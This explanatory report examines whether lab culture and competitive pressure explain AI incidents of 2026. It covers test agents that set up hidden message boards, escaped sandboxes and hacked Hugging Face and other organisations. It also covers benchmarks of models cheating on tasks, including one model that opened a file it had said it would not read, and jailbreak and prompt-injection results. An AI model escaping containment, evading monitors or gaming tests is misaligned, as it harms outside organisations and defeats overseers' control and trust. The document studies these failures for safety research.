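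Other people make the connection more readily. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, who was judging from outside the company, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". OpenAI's internal "Code Orange" message of October 2025 did cite competitive pressure, but it was about the chatbot and its users.

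Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes researchers at OpenAI setting a new model to work on a famous mathematics problem after they saw rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Both companies were also preparing to go public. The work on the problem took place in September, two months after the break-in, so it shows that rivalry could influence OpenAI's researchers, but not that it influenced the July tests.

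Documents and testimony support the claim that executives put release dates ahead of more monitoring. It is a reasonable guess that they did so because of a rival.

### Would better escalation have prevented it?

If the deadlines had been the same but news of a problem had quickly reached someone with the authority to stop the work, the effect would have depended on when that happened.

In late May, OpenAI was still training the models involved. The agents that set up the second message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI believes that training rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and it found that the more serious cases rose sharply over one training run. If someone had responded to the May sighting by pausing training and closing the channel, the finished model might have been less inclined to behave this way. This bears on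 the strong claim, because failing to act on the report may have changed the model itself as well as letting a faulty one continue. Agents were already misusing the server before 26 May, and OpenAI has not published how much of the habit developed after that date, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have spared OpenAI the damage to its server in early July. But the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that began after the restart, so to prevent it, staff would also have had to delay those tests until they understood what the agents were doing.

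The best opportunity was between 5 and 7 July, when the tests had already stopped. Leaders who knew about the earlier sightings could have kept the tests off, or restarted them with monitors. But they might not have done so, since the responders on 27 June knew about the message board and on-call staff still let the test continue. Perhaps hacking did not look very alarming in a test that asked agents to hack. This could be a case of normalisation of deviance, though nobody has published the reasoning behind the decision. It is also easy to overestimate how clear the warnings were without knowing how many other strange reports OpenAI's staff received that spring and rightly ignored.

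### Would more time have prevented it?

If OpenAI had been in less of a hurry, its staff could have extended the monitors to these tests, as the two employees had in effect asked, even if reporting had been just as poor. The monitors already existed, so this would mainly have taken engineering work and computing power. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The version it had in July might have done worse, because by August the company had studied the incident. An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

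Staff with more time might also have dealt with the 198 unsolved tasks, for example by giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed impossible. OpenAI could also fairly easily have run the test with the standing instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. When it repeated part of the test that way after the incident, it found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. Instructions like these might lower a model's score somewhat, but a lab with enough time could run the test with and without them.

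Extra time spent only on the server would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI had already tested the environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. A two-week repair might have strengthened the server without changing the agents that attacked it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, so OpenAI's own habits cannot be the whole explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because of its bad security and "sloppy model training practices". He added that the other companies were not much better. Similar incidents at several labs could mean that the technical problem is hard for everyone, or that all the labs are rushing.

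The two months after the break-in were too short to change a culture, but they offer rough evidence that attention and money do not quickly solve the technical problem. OpenAI had redirected staff to safety, spent heavily on monitoring and paused some of its training. Yet in late September it revealed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other cases nobody had noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

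Even so, the agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems, and several more days passed before OpenAI noticed. Monitors with a clear instruction to stop the test would probably have prevented the attack or ended it early, even if they could not have stopped the agents from trying. Poor escalation and haste explain the damage to Hugging Face better than they explain the agents' behaviour, which had more to do with what training had rewarded. The sighting in May is the main reason to think that poor escalation and haste also contributed to the behaviour.

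### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's August account acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The changes it announced correspond closely to the events of May to July:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|
| A team's sighting in May did not lead to action. | Define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond. |
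| Monitors were not running on the tests. | Require them for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. |
| On-call staff let a test continue after an alert. | For the most severe alerts, expect staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. |
| Tests restarted before leaders understood the problem. | Specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. |

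The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it makes doubt a reason to pause a test. In June, a test continued unless someone saw a good enough reason to stop it. NASA's managers did not treat doubt as a reason to delay the Challenger launch. The rule also makes it easier for a junior employee to stop an expensive test, since they can point to a decision the company has already made.

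The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity, so agents could have up to an hour. A response within an hour would have been soon enough in July, but faster agents might need less time. OpenAI is working on ways to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

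The old habits could continue under the rule. Someone still has to decide which alerts count as most severe, and staff under pressure to finish a test could be too quick to call an alert false, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes were. OpenAI could let outsiders check for this by publishing how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause and how often staff misjudge an alert.

The monitors must also be able to follow a model's reasoning. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak was trying to find out why this had become harder with the company's newest family of models.

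## Do more careful labs build safer models?

OpenAI's break-in is a single case, so it can't establish that more careful labs build safer models. Testing that claim requires ranking labs by culture, ranking their models by behaviour, and checking whether the two rankings match. Outsiders now have rough versions of both rankings.

### Grading a lab from outside

The best-known ranking of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them returned. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

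| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Very little of the index measures culture. One of its 37 indicators covers whether employees feel they can safely report a concern, and the institute admits that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can't always tell whether a company is careless or just discloses little. Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company objected that the index doesn't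 suit how it develops models, which anyone can download and modify.

OpenAI's result shows how much graders can miss. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its work with outside testers. The graders had no way of knowing that a team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a forbidden message board about a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and that the company had not acted on it.

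### Policies on paper

Another way to compare labs is to read their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by copying their peers.

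The low scores come partly from vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their commitments. Most also assigned no one to challenge decisions independently. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

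These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents describe. The scores could therefore overrate a company whose lawyers write good documents that it doesn't follow, and underrate a small company that has excellent habits but never wrote them down.

Meta is an example of the gap between policy and practice. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give more weight to the enforcement than to the policy.

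### Asking the staff

Learning about a lab's culture directly requires talking to the people who work there. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, are asked to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's suggested signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. These are effectively safety climate surveys, and staff who know a regulator may see the results have a reason to answer in their employer's favour.

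Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors interview staff, read records of how the company made its safety decisions, and periodically reassess its safety culture. They also want rules that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. They define four levels of assurance and place the best of current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that.

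Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors interview staff in the same way at every lab, outsiders could compare the labs' cultures for the first time. Until then, any ranking of labs by culture is mostly based on their disclosures and written policies.

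### The same tests on several labs' models

Models are easier to compare than labs. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents from seven companies difficult tasks and a chance to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues, but the image file mentions another file that contains the coordinates. An agent that notices this is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the other file. The tasks fall into ten categories, including mathematics and chess, and an agent's overall score is the average of its category scores.

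Six of the seven companies are also in the Future of Life Institute's index:

| Company | Index score | Cheating rate in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5), 46% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 47% (GPT-6 Astra), 72% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 75% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 78% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 75% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

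The two rankings roughly agree. If each company is scored by the average of its models, the correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only six companies, luck alone would produce a match this good about one time in fifteen. If each company is scored by its worst model, the correlation falls to about 0.5. This is weak support for the strong claim, and it concerns the index rather than culture itself.

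Models from the same lab also differ widely. Anthropic's two models are 35 points apart, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, cheated about 49% of the time on nearly the same set of tasks where Opus 5.5 cheated 11%. Anthropic's culture probably did not change that much between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Its training may have, since the company spent part of 2026 repairing tasks that rewarded cheating, but Phan and colleagues did not test what caused the improvement.

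Meta's good result depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. In the nine categories that use tools, Muse Spark cheated about 42% of the time with Meta's own software and 97% of the time with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed in the same comparison, so a lab's rank can depend on which software the tester chooses.

A second test produced similar rankings but very different rates of cheating. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December with its own test of reward hacking. Labs hire the company for private evaluations, but it pays for the public ones itself and controls the findings. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. *New Independent Tracker Finds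 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also lists GPT-6 Astra among the models below 10%, but that model cheated on 47% of CheatBench, so no single rate can measure how honest a model is.

Rankings also change with the kind of safety measured. Whitehead reports that Google's Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. The order is different again for resistance to misuse. In July the research non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models, looking for reusable tricks that would make a model help with most of the dangerous requests in a field such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding such a trick at about $58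 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,000.

This is the clearest difference between labs in any of these tests, and it has little to do with unsolved scientific problems. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against, and it says existing engineering could have prevented the weaknesses. Whether a lab does such work depends on its priorities. But Google, whose index score is three times xAI's, had left a weakness that was nearly as easy to exploit.

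Among the labs with the best grades, the gaps are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its hacking tests and looked for actions that broke the rules. All five tried to cheat, at rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for the three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for the two Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. This supports the strong claim, because labs control training, but a lab can also choose a good method by luck or for commercial reasons.

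### The case against xAI

People who think carelessness explains bad models often point to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a software update that had restored old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. The same week, the company released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. In January 2026, users used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers, then blocked such edits of real people a few days later.

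The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a worrying test result to a decision about release. A company without either could easily miss a bad instruction or launch an image editor without asking how people would abuse it, so the weak claim fits both episodes well.

The two Grok failures are weaker evidence for the strong claim that a bad climate produces a worse model. xAI said that the July fault came from the instructions around the model and that removing them ended it. In January, Grok did what users asked, and the company had not put enough limits on what they could ask for. Both failures concern what xAI allowed its model to do, and neither shows that the company's climate had made the model itself worse.

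Grok's cheating rates come closer to supporting the strong claim. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* also reports that loss-of-control risk rose sharply in the Grok models but stayed low in the GPT and Claude families. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about as often as Grok 4.7 in CheatBench and more often in Gray Swan's test. Grok also answers many users in public, so journalists see its failures at once, while a chatbot's terrible reply in a private conversation may never make the news.

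### Similar break-ins at better-rated labs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic found that Claude models had hacked three organisations from test environments that its staff believed to be sealed. The earliest case was in April 2026. One model had uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

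Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by 9 September. It said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. It still considered their behaviour misaligned because they had explained away signs that their targets were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

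OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, while Anthropic's staff had accidentally left a way out. But both labs lost track of what their models were doing. OpenAI took about a week to notice, and Anthropic, which had the best grade in the index, overlooked its earliest case for about three months.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also hold the top four places in the index. Taken at face value, this would mean that companies with better grades have more break-ins.

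### Why incident counts mislead

A more likely explanation is that the same companies search for break-ins and admit to them. Anthropic's count would have stayed at zero if it had not gone back through its records. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR making a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenAI's detection and reporting of the model's cheating was "a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices". As with Edmondson's hospital teams, labs that report more errors may be more honest about them.

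The number of escapes a lab records also depends on how many tests it runs. Suppose one lab runs 5,000 hacking tests a year and its models escape in 0.1% of them, while another runs 500 and its models escape in 0.6%. The first lab has five escapes and the second has three, although the second lab's models are six times as likely to escape in any one test. These numbers are invented. Labs don't publish the real ones, so outsiders can't convert a count of escapes into a rate.

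Capability also distorts the count. On matched tasks in CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and used fewer of the clues they found. A lab a year behind the leaders could have a worse culture but no break-ins, because its models can't yet get out of a test environment.

### Too few labs to find a cause

The cross-lab tests avoid most of these problems because they give every model the same tasks, but they still can't show what made one lab's models better. The six companies covered by both the index and CheatBench also differ in age, money, computing power, staff and customers, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. For example, a lab that mainly sells coding tools has a commercial reason to stop its models from cheating on code, regardless of how its staff feel about speaking up. No statistical method can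 separate at least six possible explanations with data from only six companies.

Changes inside one lab are more informative, because much else stays the same. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its abilities. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The improvement was so quick that OpenAI's extra spending on safety after the break-in is a more likely cause than a change of culture.

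The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this evaluation awareness limits its results. Phan and colleagues found that agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less than the others. That is a little reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

### What if nobody knows how to make a safe model?

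Some researchers think the main problem is technical rather than cultural. Labs train models to maximise a score that only approximates what people want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, treat reward hacking as a structural result of that approach, which no particular choice of training would remove. AISI notes that developers have known about cheating in frontier models for more than a year, and that training it away may not be easy. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research questions instead of safeguards when they address the danger of losing control of a very capable model. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company more than a D+ for how well it has prepared for such extreme risks.

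The formula for an unsafe release shows what would follow. Suppose that 95% of models have a serious defect (d = 0.95) and that tests miss nearly all of these defects. The careful lab misses 90% and releases 5% of the models it knows to be defective, while the hurried lab misses 95% and releases 30%:

- Careful lab: 0.95 × [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05] ≈ 86%
- Hurried lab: 0.95 × [0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3] ≈ 92%

In the earlier example, where defects were rarer and tests could find most of them, the hurried lab was three times as likely to release an unsafe model. Here its habits make almost no difference, because it releases 30% of the models it knows are defective but hardly ever knows that a model is defective. The chance that two releases are both safe is about 2% for the careful lab and below 1% for the hurried one.

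This argument is more convincing for some defects than for others. Cheating rates in CheatBench run from 11% to 78%, and two of FAR.AI's four models resisted attacks that broke the other two. Labs working with the same science would get similar results if difficulty explained everything, so they can plainly do better or worse on these faults. But even Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in CheatBench, cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. For a fault that a model actively hides, such as a willingness to deceive its developers, a figure like m = 0.9 is possible, but nobody knows the true value.

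The calculation also assumes that a lab releases every model that passes its tests. A careful lab might notice how little its tests can detect, and wait. Let w be the chance that it holds back a model with no known defect because it doesn't trust the result. The formula becomes:

chance of an unsafe release = d × [m × (1 − w) + (1 − m) × r]

If the careful lab waits half the time, its chance of an unsafe release falls from 86% to 43%. If it waits nine times in ten, the chance falls to 9%. Culture could therefore matter most when tests are poor, because the most valuable habit then is doubting a good result.

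Waiting has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The lab would also hold back some safe models, a rival might release something worse in the meantime, and a model kept inside the lab can still do harm there, as the break-ins showed. A delay reduces d or m only if someone uses the time to improve training or testing.

It is also unclear whether even the best-rated labs wait for this reason. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations, but it did so because it knew the model was good at finding security flaws. That summer it learned that its pre-release tests had missed serious misbehaviour, but it still released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The tests may have improved in between, and waiting until they were trustworthy might have delayed every model for years.

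### When everyone agrees

People in a pleasant, unified lab may find it especially hard to question its decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the term "groupthink" in the 1970s, studied close-knit groups that made terrible decisions. President Kennedy's advisers, for example, approved the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 although some had private doubts. In Janis's account, members of such groups hold back without being threatened, because they like and respect each other and don't want to spoil the agreement.

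A lab that sees itself as more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to be lenient with itself. If its staff believe a less responsible rival would otherwise lead the field, they can treat almost any release as the safer option. That belief may be correct, but it is also convenient, and staff who joined because of it are poorly placed to question it.

The same can happen between labs and the outsiders who check them. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, an opinion essay on the forum LessWrong that offers no measurements, complains that safety researchers go easy on the labs because they move in the same social circles and know the staff as competent, well-meaning people. Someone who shares this view could read METR's reassuring words about GPT-5.6 Sol as an example, while someone who doesn't could read them as a sensible point about honest reporting. A tester with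 no ties to the labs would be easier to believe but would also find it harder to get access to them.

Good results can also reassure people too much. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities they had planted. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could judge its ability. It wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its skill and that it shouldn't look, but in its next action it opened the colleague's file. Reading only its stated intentions would have given too favourable an impression of its behaviour.

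Shared assumptions can lead reviewers to miss faults even when everyone is diligent. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a fault. If they think independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they share the same training and blind spot, they may all miss it together, 50% of the time, and adding five more reviewers like them wouldn't help. Adding one equally able outsider with different assumptions would reduce that to 25%.

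## Do a lab's safety promises hold when rivals are close?

Labs can guard against shared blind spots and convenient reasoning by deciding in advance which test results will stop a release, as they do in their safety frameworks. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are weak, but harder to keep when a model nears the limit just as a competitor is about to release something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their promises to take rivals into account.

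### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability if it could greatly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of danger. The company promised not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

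The update added an exception for cases where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

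OpenAI justified the exception by arguing that a careless rival makes the world more dangerous and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can help. If one chatbot already helps people make a weapon, a refusal from another protects fewer people. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The main objection is that the least careful lab could set everyone's standard. Suppose that safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and that OpenAI's score 80 and a careless rival's score 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival, as could any other lab that adopted the same exception. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but each lab would apply it to itself, and several labs could each conclude that they were adding only a little risk.

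Rivals' influence on this change is explicit, because OpenAI names them in the text. But the exception only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was using the exception, and it did not invoke it when it described its safeguards in August 2026. The update also removed political persuasion from the framework, a loosening that did not involve competitors. OpenAI said political persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

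### From months of testing to days

Four days before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

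The sources also criticised the tests. Testers can give a model extra training in a subject such as biology, then test it again to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. OpenAI had committed to doing this, but reportedly did it only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, versions of a model from before the end of training, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

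OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the shorter testing time, since a program can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving out the extra training.

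Some sources said OpenAI shortened the tests to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A person who knew about the testing of the o3 model said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", and called this reckless (Windows Central reprints the remarks). The two motives overlap, because customers who have to wait may go to a rival, but a company with no rivals might also hurry to satisfy eager customers. The evidence that rivalry shortened the tests therefore rests on insiders' beliefs about their employer's motives.

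It is also unclear whether shorter testing caused OpenAI to miss a serious fault. OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o less than two weeks after the report, but its tests did not measure sycophancy, so a few more weeks of them would probably not have caught the problem.

The framework did not guarantee testers a set number of weeks. A lab can therefore cut testing time sharply without changing its policy, and outsiders may find out only if someone tells a journalist.

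### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The company later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

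The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that promise. In it, the company lists measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

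Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. Anthropic in its policy and Kaplan in his interview both gave rivalry as a reason, so the evidence that rivalry played a part is stronger than it is for OpenAI's shorter tests. But Anthropic was responding to a situation it expected, and had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

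Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it harder to argue that they are safe but does not prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The US government had not acted as Anthropic hoped. Anthropic might also eventually need some safeguards that no company can put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers full protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

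The old promise may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if Anthropic had declared a model dangerous enough to cross a threshold, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to make the declaration.

Anthropic now makes different promises for different competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
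|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
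| A close race in which some rivals are careless, or nobody can tell | To keep its existing protections, publish safety goals and report on risks, with no promise to pause |

"Highly capable" means a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Outsiders would most want a promise to pause in the situation described in the last row, because competitive pressure is strongest there.

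The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and that some of them decided no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure. Thezvi thought this explanation left a lot out, but did not think it was wrong.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were also unhappy at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now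 starts from a lower standard than under those policies and will raise it if rivals are careful or far behind.

They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Even so, they see a loss, because a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report that reaches the same conclusion is unlikely to get the same reaction.

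Semafor reports that a member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company was no longer tying itself to the mast. Critics could use the same image against the company, because Odysseus had his crew tie him up knowing that he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens. A rule that a company can rewrite whenever circumstances change offers less protection, and Anthropic had revised this one four more times by 8 July 2026.

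### The pauses of summer 2026

A few months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks when it learned that its models had attacked outside systems, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI had done something similar after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's decision. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use internet tools. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, with no start date.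 Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

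This directly tested the 2025 framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it described a partial halt, in which many research jobs involving Astra stayed paused but some training and testing went ahead under the strictest security rules. OpenAI could argue that it had specified those safeguards, and that on 18 August it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. A critic could answer that OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

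OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became this capable. But the company was still rewriting it when Astra may already have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI did not say how much the slowdown cost, but it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Customers never see monitoring of internal research, so it is better evidence of restraint than a safety feature that OpenAI could advertise. However, the monitoring also protects the company from another embarrassing and legally risky attack.

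Anthropic appears to have gone beyond its first pause. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving model capabilities to safety. Zarkesh left Anthropic in late summer and is otherwise critical of it, which makes the praise more believable.

These pauses show that a lab can slow down while its rivals are close, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The two leaders slowed at about the same time, so neither gave the other a long head start. Both had very recently had serious incidents. More than a thousand employees of frontier labs had also signed an open letter asking for a way to slow AI development if necessary, and Fortune (2026) reports that the pauses were partly a response to it.

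Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of leaving each company to decide when to slow down. He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Both companies soon rejoined the race. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. The extra safeguards may have made both models safer, but the labs were again releasing their best models within days of each other.

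In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found a similar view among AI leaders in September, after the pauses. The summer's events suggest that a leading lab can stop some of its training for a few weeks and keep its place, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

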